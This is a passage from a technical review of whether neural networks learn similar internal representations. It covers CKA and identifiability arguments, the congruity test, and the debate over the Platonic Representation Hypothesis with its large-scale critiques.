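For example, suppose the input consists of two unrelated numbers a and b with equal variance, and the task is to output a. One network has the hidden units (a, 0) and another has (a, 10b). Both output the value of the first unit, so they give the same answer for every input. Linear CKA between their hidden layers is only about 0.01, because b, which is irrelevant to the task, dominates the distances in the second network.

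This example also shows why studying a representation in isolation can be misleading. In the second network, b is by far the strongest direction and a linear readout recovers it perfectly, yet it has no effect on what the network does. Changing the activations along that direction and watching the output would reveal this.

Favouring small weights removes most of this freedom. The squared weights sum to 2 in the first network (1 + 1) and 102 in the second (1 + 100 + 1), so a penalty on large weights would favour the first. Maheswaranathan and colleagues cite a proof by Saxe and colleagues that deep linear networks that solve a task optimally with the smallest possible weights all have the same representational geometry. Whether real networks share a geometry may therefore depend less on the task than on what else training rewards.

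Ordinary training includes only a mild penalty of this kind, or none. Mutlu used none, so nothing in the final phase favored removing unneeded remains of the earlier phases. That may be why the difference persisted, and repeating the experiment with a penalty would test this explanation.

### When outputs do fix the last layer

Identifiability results state the conditions under which the opposite holds, and equal outputs force two representations to agree. The best-known case concerns the last hidden layer of a classifier or language model. Such a network gives each class k a score w_k · h(x), where h(x) is the last hidden layer's response to the input x, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

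p(k | x) = exp(w_k · h(x)) / Σⱼ exp(w_j · h(x))

The sum in the denominator is the same for every class, so it cancels when one probability is divided by another:

log [p(k | x) / p(0 | x)] = (w_k − w₀) · h(x)

Suppose the layer has d units. Choose d classes, apart from class 0, whose weight differences w_k − w₀ are linearly independent, and stack these differences as the rows of a matrix L. The d logarithms then form a list r(x) = Lh(x). A second network with the same width has its own matrix L′ and representation h′, and r′(x) = L′h′(x). If the two networks give the same probabilities for every input, then r(x) = r′(x), and therefore

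h′(x) = L′⁻¹L h(x)

The two representations are the same up to a linear map. (If the scores include a constant for each class, the map also includes a constant shift, which centring removes.)

The conclusion applies only to the last hidden layer. Even there, two networks' representations can differ by any invertible linear map, so CCA between them would be 1 while CKA and RSA could be much lower. The conclusion also requires at least d + 1 classes, where d is the number of units in the layer. Ten classes give at most nine independent differences, which fix at most nine directions in a layer with 192 units. A language model with 1,024 units in its last hidden layer and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can easily meet the condition.

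If a property can be read linearly from the last layer of such a language model, a researcher could expect to read it the same way from every other model with the same output probabilities. The distances and angles between the representations of different inputs could still differ from model to model.

### When outputs are only nearly equal

Separately trained networks never give exactly the same probabilities, and small differences can matter a lot. Suppose two networks sort images into four classes and each have two units in their last hidden layer. In each network, all images of a class produce the same activations, and the score of a class is ten times the dot product of the image's activations and that class's activations.

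| Class | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Ship | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Truck | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

Both networks give the correct class a probability of about 0.9999 for every image. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, is about 0.0005. But no linear map turns one layer into the other. Cats and ships lie opposite each other in network 1, and a linear map would keep them opposite. In network 2 they are at right angles. With equally many images per class, the two canonical correlations are 1 and 0, and linear CKA is 0.5.

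If the scores are twenty times the dot product instead of ten, both networks become more confident and their probabilities become even more alike, but CKA stays at 0.5.

The derivation above explains why. It uses the logarithms of ratios between probabilities, and these can differ widely when the probabilities themselves are all close to zero. For a picture of a cat, the logarithm of the ratio of dog to cat is −10 in network 1 and −20 in network 2. If the lists of logarithms differ by e(x) = r′(x) − r(x), then

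h′(x) = L′⁻¹L h(x) + L′⁻¹e(x)

The two networks' representations are close to a linear map of each other only if e(x) is small and stays small when multiplied by L′⁻¹. Networks can have equal accuracy, give the same answers and even assign nearly equal probabilities without meeting this condition.

A researcher who wants to apply an interpretation of one network's last layer to another can first compare the log-probabilities the two networks give to unlikely answers. This is a more demanding check than comparing their top answers. Large differences in these log-probabilities are a reason to expect different geometry, even if the top answers match closely.

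### Telling whether two networks use the same method

Most interpretability researchers want to know how a network computes its answer. Equal outputs or a single similarity score cannot establish that two networks compute their answers in the same way. Model stitching cannot establish this either, because it can join networks that rely on different information. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes a test that uses variants of each network as a reference point.

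They first make variants of network A by altering parts that have no effect on its behaviour in the task, and do the same for network B. Each round of the test asks whether one variant of A is at least as similar to another variant of A as it is to B, and then asks the same question from B's side. Each yes counts as one point. If s is the total after n rounds, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

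If A and B use the same method, B should look like another variant of A. Each answer is then yes about half the time, s/n is about 1, and congruity is close to 1. If they use different methods, a network's own variants are always more similar, s/n is 2, and congruity is 0.

Sun and Toneva tried this on networks whose methods they knew, because they had written them by hand. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six methods sort the list and check the result, and the other two count duplicates. They built 100 Transformers for each method, and all 600 were at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between networks with the same method. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting.

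They then applied the test to trained language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with the right name. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models of two sizes share one circuit for this, and that Pythia models of many sizes share a different one. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but only 0.13 between them. An interpretation of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model may therefore also hold for the 2.8-billion-parameter one, which is much harder to analyze.

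The hand-written networks are better evidence than GPT-2 and Pythia, which also differ in architecture and training text. Sun and Toneva also could not explain why some pairs from different families scored so high. Because the test alters the parts of a network that don't matter for the task, researchers must first find the parts that matter in every network. The test can then save them from explaining those parts a second time.

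## Whether networks trained on different data and modalities converge

An image model and a language model can't receive the same input, so researchers compare them by giving the image model a picture and the language model its caption. They record each model's responses in a separate table, with a picture and its caption in matching rows. If pictures that the image model represents similarly tend to have captions that the language model represents similarly, a shared task or training set in the usual sense can't explain the match.

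### The hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) claim in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks represent inputs in increasingly similar ways, even if they differ in training objective, data and modality, because all of them approach the same "statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, pictures and sentences are shadows of the events behind them.

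Huh and colleagues give three reasons why larger and more capable models should converge. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, because each task adds constraints. Larger networks can also express more functions, so if one best representation exists, two large networks are more likely to come close to it than two small ones. Finally, training tends to favour simple solutions, and they suppose that this tendency grows with size, which would keep large networks from fitting the data in different, needlessly complicated ways.

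The argument from size depends on there being a single best representation. But a task can leave much of the hidden representation undetermined, as with the deep linear networks in the previous section, so convergence has to depend largely on the preference for simple solutions.

### A world where convergence is certain

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealized world in which convergence follows mathematically. This world is a sequence of separate events, each with exactly one picture and one description, which no other event shares.

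A contrastive learner sees pairs of observations and learns to tell pairs that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Let P(a, b) be the probability of a and b as a close pair, and P(a) and P(b) their separate probabilities. The odds that a pair is real are proportional to P(a, b)/(P(a)P(b)). The learner uses the dot product of its two representations, f(a) · f(b), as its estimate of the logarithm of these odds. A perfect learner therefore ends with

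f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + c

where c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of a and b, which is high if they occur together more often than chance would produce.

Pictures and descriptions each correspond one to one with events, so the probabilities on the right are the same for both. An image learner and a text learner therefore learn the same dot products, apart from the constant. The constant cancels when distances are computed from the dot products, so every distance is the same for both learners.

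Real text does not meet the one-to-one condition. Suppose cows appear in photographs with probability 0.10, grass with probability 0.20, and both together with probability 0.08. The ratio of the joint probability to the product of the separate ones is 0.08/0.02 = 4, so the PMI is about 1.4. Writers rarely mention the grass, so in text its probability might be 0.05 and the joint probability 0.005, with cows still at 0.10. The ratio is then 1 and the PMI is 0. Only the image learner therefore treats cows and grass as related.

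Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof holds only for one-to-one observations. For other cases, they suggest a weaker version in which the information shared by two kinds of data limits how well the models can align.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" illustrates the idea with colours. It arranges pixel colours from small photographs so that two colours are close together if they have high pointwise mutual information, meaning they occur within four pixels of each other more often than chance would predict. It also arranges 20 colour words by the distances between their representations in language models. Both arrangements roughly match the way people perceive colours. With so few words, this is more an illustration than a test.

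### The original test

The main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. Huh and colleagues averaged each language model's activations over each caption's tokens, and took one summary vector per layer from each image model. They then computed mutual kNN, the share of each item's k = 10 nearest neighbours that two models have in common, for every pair of layers and reported the highest score.

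Language models that predicted text better had representations more similar to those of the image models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Similarity was highest for CLIP, an image model trained on images paired with captions, and decreased after CLIP was trained further on image classification. In a separate comparison of 78 image models, those that solved more tasks had representations more similar to each other.

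The best score between image and language models was only 0.16, so on average the models shared fewer than two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and the maximum of 1 is noise or a major difference.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* adopted mutual kNN after CKA had shown only a very weak trend. It argues that models need not agree on exactly how dissimilar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. That is reasonable, but it weakens the link between the theory and the evidence because, as *From Plato to Aristotle* points out, the theory's idealized learners agree on all distances, whereas mutual kNN checks only which items are neighbours.

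### Neighbourhoods without global geometry

Gröger and colleagues repeated the test on 204 pairs of image and language models, using as many image–caption pairs as the original test. They calibrated each score by shuffling which caption went with which image and repeating the search over layers, then correlated the calibrated scores with the language models' ability.

| Measure | Correlation with language ability, raw | After calibration |
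|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual kNN (k = 10) | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The raw CKA correlation of 0.86 is consistent with the weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw, because a score can correlate strongly with ability even if it rises only slightly.

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models increasingly agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis and describe it as a refinement of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Two models with the same global geometry must have the same neighbourhoods, but the reverse is not true. Video models gave a similar result, although agreement rose with language ability only for the larger ones.

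The evidence for shared neighbourhoods is stronger than the evidence against shared geometry. The correlation of 0.45 is lower than 0.86 but still above zero. Calibrating the highest score over all layers can hide a real trend, as explained earlier. The 204 pairs also come from only three families of language models and five of image models, so they are far from independent.

Gröger and colleagues also found no alignment after calibration when they used CKA with a narrow RBF kernel, and they conclude that distances even between close neighbours differ across models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because shuffled pairings score as high as the real ones when the kernel is very narrow.

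### From a thousand candidates to 15 million

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections, the largest of which held 15 million image–caption pairs from the web. They mainly compared DINOv2, an image model trained without labels or text, with the language model OpenLLaMA.

| Neighbours counted | 1,024 candidates | 15 million candidates |
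|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |
| k = 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |

When k grew with the collection, so that it always covered 1 percent of the items, agreement stayed about the same.

Scores between models of the same modality fell much less. At k = 1, two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes scored between 0.59 and 0.62 for every collection up to a million items, and two DINOv2 models scored between 0.35 and 0.45. The image–text score at the same k fell roughly fiftyfold, from 0.058 to 0.001. The OpenLLaMA and DINOv2 pairs each came from a single model family, which makes agreement easier. DINOv2 and CLIP, which don't share a training recipe, agreed less, but no same-modality score fell by more than about half.

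Koepke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations. The score still fell when they reselected the best layers for each collection and when they used other image and language models. They also had a language model write new descriptions, averaging 478 words, for a million images. The richer descriptions raised the scores but did not stop the decline.

### When "local" means "coarse"

Both analyses can be right, because "local" refers to a different scale in each. Ten neighbours are about 1 percent of a set of 1,024 items. Suppose the set covers 100 equally common topics, such as churches, maps and football players. Each topic then has about ten items, so two models can share most of an item's ten neighbours if both group items by topic. In a set of 15 million, each topic has 150,000 items, and the models would have to represent much finer details similarly to share the same ten neighbours.

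For a photograph of a car, an image model's matches may be other cars in the same pose, while a language model's may be captions that name the same make. Both sets of matches are sensible, but they don't overlap. In a dataset with only a few cars, both models would have to match the same ones.

Calibration doesn't remove this problem. Shuffling the pairs corrects for chance agreement, but ten neighbours still cover 1 percent of the set. Gröger and colleagues call neighbourhoods of this size local, while Koepke and colleagues call them coarse. The trend with language ability also depends on the share of the collection that the neighbours cover. With a million candidates, the trend disappeared at k = 10 but returned when k covered 1 percent of the collection.

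*From Plato to Aristotle* adds that a falling score doesn't necessarily mean the models disagree more. The test becomes stricter when more items fill the same space. If 1,000 items lie on a line, one unit apart, and a second model shifts each at random by up to two units, most of an item's ten nearest neighbours remain neighbours, because they lie within about five units of it. If a million items fill the same line, the ten nearest lie within about 0.005 units, and shifts of the same size replace almost all of them.

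Fixed random shifts of this kind would also have ruined agreement between two image models, but that agreement survived. Differences between models of the same modality must therefore shrink as items become more alike. The differences between image and language models apparently don't shrink, perhaps because two nearly identical photographs can have captions about different things. *From Plato to Aristotle* similarly conjectures that agreement falls to zero if one model separates items that the other places arbitrarily close together. The change of scale therefore explains part of the collapse, but the contrast with same-modality pairs is still evidence of a real difference.

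### Do stronger language models still align better?

The hypothesis predicts that alignment will keep rising as language models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this with 55 language models, comparing them with DINOv2 on the original 1,024 pairs. They fitted a line to the 19 models from the original study, then checked how well it predicted the alignment of 36 newer ones:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the new models' mean)

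A perfect prediction gives 1. A negative value means that the line predicts worse than simply assigning every new model their average score.

| Measure of language ability | R² for the 36 newer models |
|---|---|
| Predicting Wikipedia text | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 0.30 |
| ARC (science questions) | −0.58 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 (logic) | −1.41 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic problems) | −1.75 |

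The line partly fit the two tests closest to ordinary text prediction, but not the tests of knowledge and reasoning. Models trained only to predict text also deviated from it, so later training in following instructions or reasoning can't fully explain the deviation. With calibrated CKA and RSA, R² was negative for all six tests.

Smoothed curves through the CKA and RSA scores flattened, which is better evidence that alignment has stopped rising than the negative R². If the new models all have similar alignment, even small prediction errors can make R² strongly negative, so a negative value doesn't prove a plateau by itself.

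The image models may be causing the plateau. Koepke and colleagues tried four sizes of DINOv2 but did not test newer image models together with newer language models. All 55 language models have public weights and at most about 70 billion parameters, so the result is not direct evidence about the largest commercial systems.

### Many captions for one image

The original test gave each image one caption, but many captions can describe the same image, and many images can fit the same caption. Koepke and colleagues used one dataset with 11 generated captions per image and another with 12 generated images per caption. Mutual kNN at k = 10 fell from 0.110 to 0.008 as they added captions, and from 0.119 to 0.012 as they added images.

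Most of this drop comes from the measure. A caption's ten nearest neighbours are usually other captions of the same image. Those captions all belong to one picture, whose nearest neighbours in the image model are other pictures. The two lists can therefore hardly overlap, however similar the representations are. CKA and RSA barely changed on the same data.

Koepke and colleagues therefore treat the result as a limitation of the test. It shows that the original scores depended on a pairing that real data rarely has, but it isn't evidence that image and language models disagree.

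### Where images and text part on ImageNet

Agreement between two models of the same modality provides a ceiling for agreement across modalities. Koepke and colleagues compared the vision model DINOv2 with 12 language models, using ImageNet photographs paired with generated descriptions of different lengths, and calibrated all the scores.

| Comparison | Image–text agreement as a share of the image–image ceiling (percent) |
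|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92 |
| RSA, all images | 51–58 |
| RSA, images of the same class | 77–85 |

CKA is high because it depends mostly on a few strong directions, with the top three in each model accounting for 80 percent of the CKA weight. RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA was 0.75 when Koepke and colleagues kept only those three, but fell to 0.55 when they kept all the directions. Adding the weaker directions hardly changed the agreement between two image models or two language models, so these directions contain fine structure, not just noise, that is consistent within each modality but differs between the two.

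Koepke and colleagues summarize this as agreement on broad categories and disagreement on detail. The last row of the table complicates that summary, because agreement within classes was much closer to its ceiling than agreement over all images. Agreement between class averages was also fairly close to its ceiling, at 0.79 compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. The largest shortfall is therefore in the distances between individual images of different classes, which make up nearly all the pairs when there are 1,000 classes. Each image's position within its class affects all of those distances, as in the networks that Mehrer and colleagues compared.

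Missing information could also lower agreement across modalities. Longer descriptions raised agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so Koepke and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap comes from how the models organize information. That is plausible but not certain, because one captioning model wrote all the descriptions and may leave out the same visual details at any length. Averaging the activations over hundreds of tokens may also blur details that the language model did represent.

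### The case for convergence

Defenders of the hypothesis can accept most of these measurements. When the neighbours compared make up 1 percent of the collection, agreement is stable from a thousand items to 15 million, and it rises with language ability at the scales tested. With ten neighbours among 15 million items, the score of 0.008 is about 12,000 times what chance would produce. However, Koepke and colleagues found that most of the matches in large collections were near-duplicates that their filters had missed.

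A shared relation between inputs can also produce different geometries. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves for a simple model that, as their data grows, two learners with different contrastive objectives converge on the same order of distances but not on the same distances. This would explain why measures based on neighbours show more similarity between networks than CKA does. However, trained networks outside the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of the paper's predictions, so the theorem is better evidence of what is possible than of what happens in practice.

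The most striking support for convergence comes from translating between models' representations without paired data. Huh and colleagues predicted that convergence would make it possible to map between two domains without examples of matching items. Jha and colleagues (2025) developed such a method for embeddings, the lists of numbers that models use to represent inputs. It relies on cycle consistency, the requirement that an embedding translated into the other model's space and back should return to where it started.

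A round trip between two models' representations can succeed even when every input is matched to the wrong partner. In layer A of the earlier example, the four inputs lie at the corners of a square. Rotating the square by 90 degrees moves every input to another input's corner, and rotating it back restores the original positions perfectly. Translation can find the right partners only if the points form an irregular shape that both models share. If it then matches new items correctly, the models must share much more than a few broad groups.

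How much this supports the hypothesis depends on which models the translation connects. Two text models may agree because they learned from similar text. For images and text, Koepke and colleagues object that successful matches made without paired examples have come from restricted settings. Schnaus and colleagues, for example, used image collections with only 100 classes. Gupta and colleagues (2026), who include Phillip Isola, a co-author of the original hypothesis, found that a rotation can map between independently trained multimodal models. But those models had already learned to connect their modalities during training.

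*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) defends the hypothesis with a more direct theoretical argument. JEPAs are networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. The paper claims to prove that JEPAs trained separately on different modalities learn the same representation up to a rotation, if the modalities show the same world and the paired views relate the same states of it. As in the original proof, the conclusion depends on how closely real data meets these conditions.

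Huh and colleagues had already answered part of the later criticism in 2024. They said that differences between the information in images and text could limit alignment, and they found that longer captions improved it. But if missing information can explain any shortfall, low alignment never counts against the hypothesis. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to estimate the shared information first and use that estimate to predict how high alignment should be.

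### The same data or the same world

Image and language models draw much of their training data from the same internet. People choose what to photograph and what to write about, and they sort both into similar categories. Koepke and colleagues note that overlapping internet data would produce broad agreement on categories. Shared data could also explain why larger models agree more, if they learn these common patterns better. It less easily explains agreement on fine details that captions don't mention, but the evidence for that agreement is also the weakest.

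The theory doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The contrastive learner recovers how often things occur together in its training data, which matches the world only if the data are a fair sample of it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* makes the related philosophical point that measures based on covariance can show that two models respond to the same things, but not whether those things are objects in the world or regularities in how people record them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align across modalities but rejects the claim about reality, on the grounds that the probability distribution of events isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. The idealized proof partly answers this objection by specifying a definite target, the table of PMI values.

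An experiment in a simulated world with known statistics could separate the explanations. A program would generate scenes, draw each one as an image and describe it in text. Researchers would train image and text networks of several sizes, with several seeds each, and compare their representations of new scenes.

| Training data for the image and text networks | If they converge on the world's structure | If shared data explains the agreement |
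|---|---|---|
| The same scenes | High agreement | High agreement |
| Different scenes, chosen in the same way | High agreement | Lower if individual scenes matter, high if the way of choosing matters |
| Different scenes, mostly kitchens for images and mostly workshops for text | Agreement rises towards the level for the same scenes as the networks grow | Agreement stays lower at every size |
| Scenes from two worlds where the same objects occur in different combinations | Low agreement | Low agreement |

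The kitchens and workshops are the decisive case because the two networks learn from different selections of scenes from the same world. Both collections would need to include some scenes of every kind, since a network can't learn about things that never appear in its data. The two-world case is a control. If the networks also agreed closely there, their agreement would come from the objects themselves or from the networks' design, not from the statistics they had learned.

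The researchers also know the true table of PMI values in the simulation, so they can check whether each network approaches it. Two networks could become more similar while both moved away from the world's real structure, for example if the images and the text left out the same rare events.
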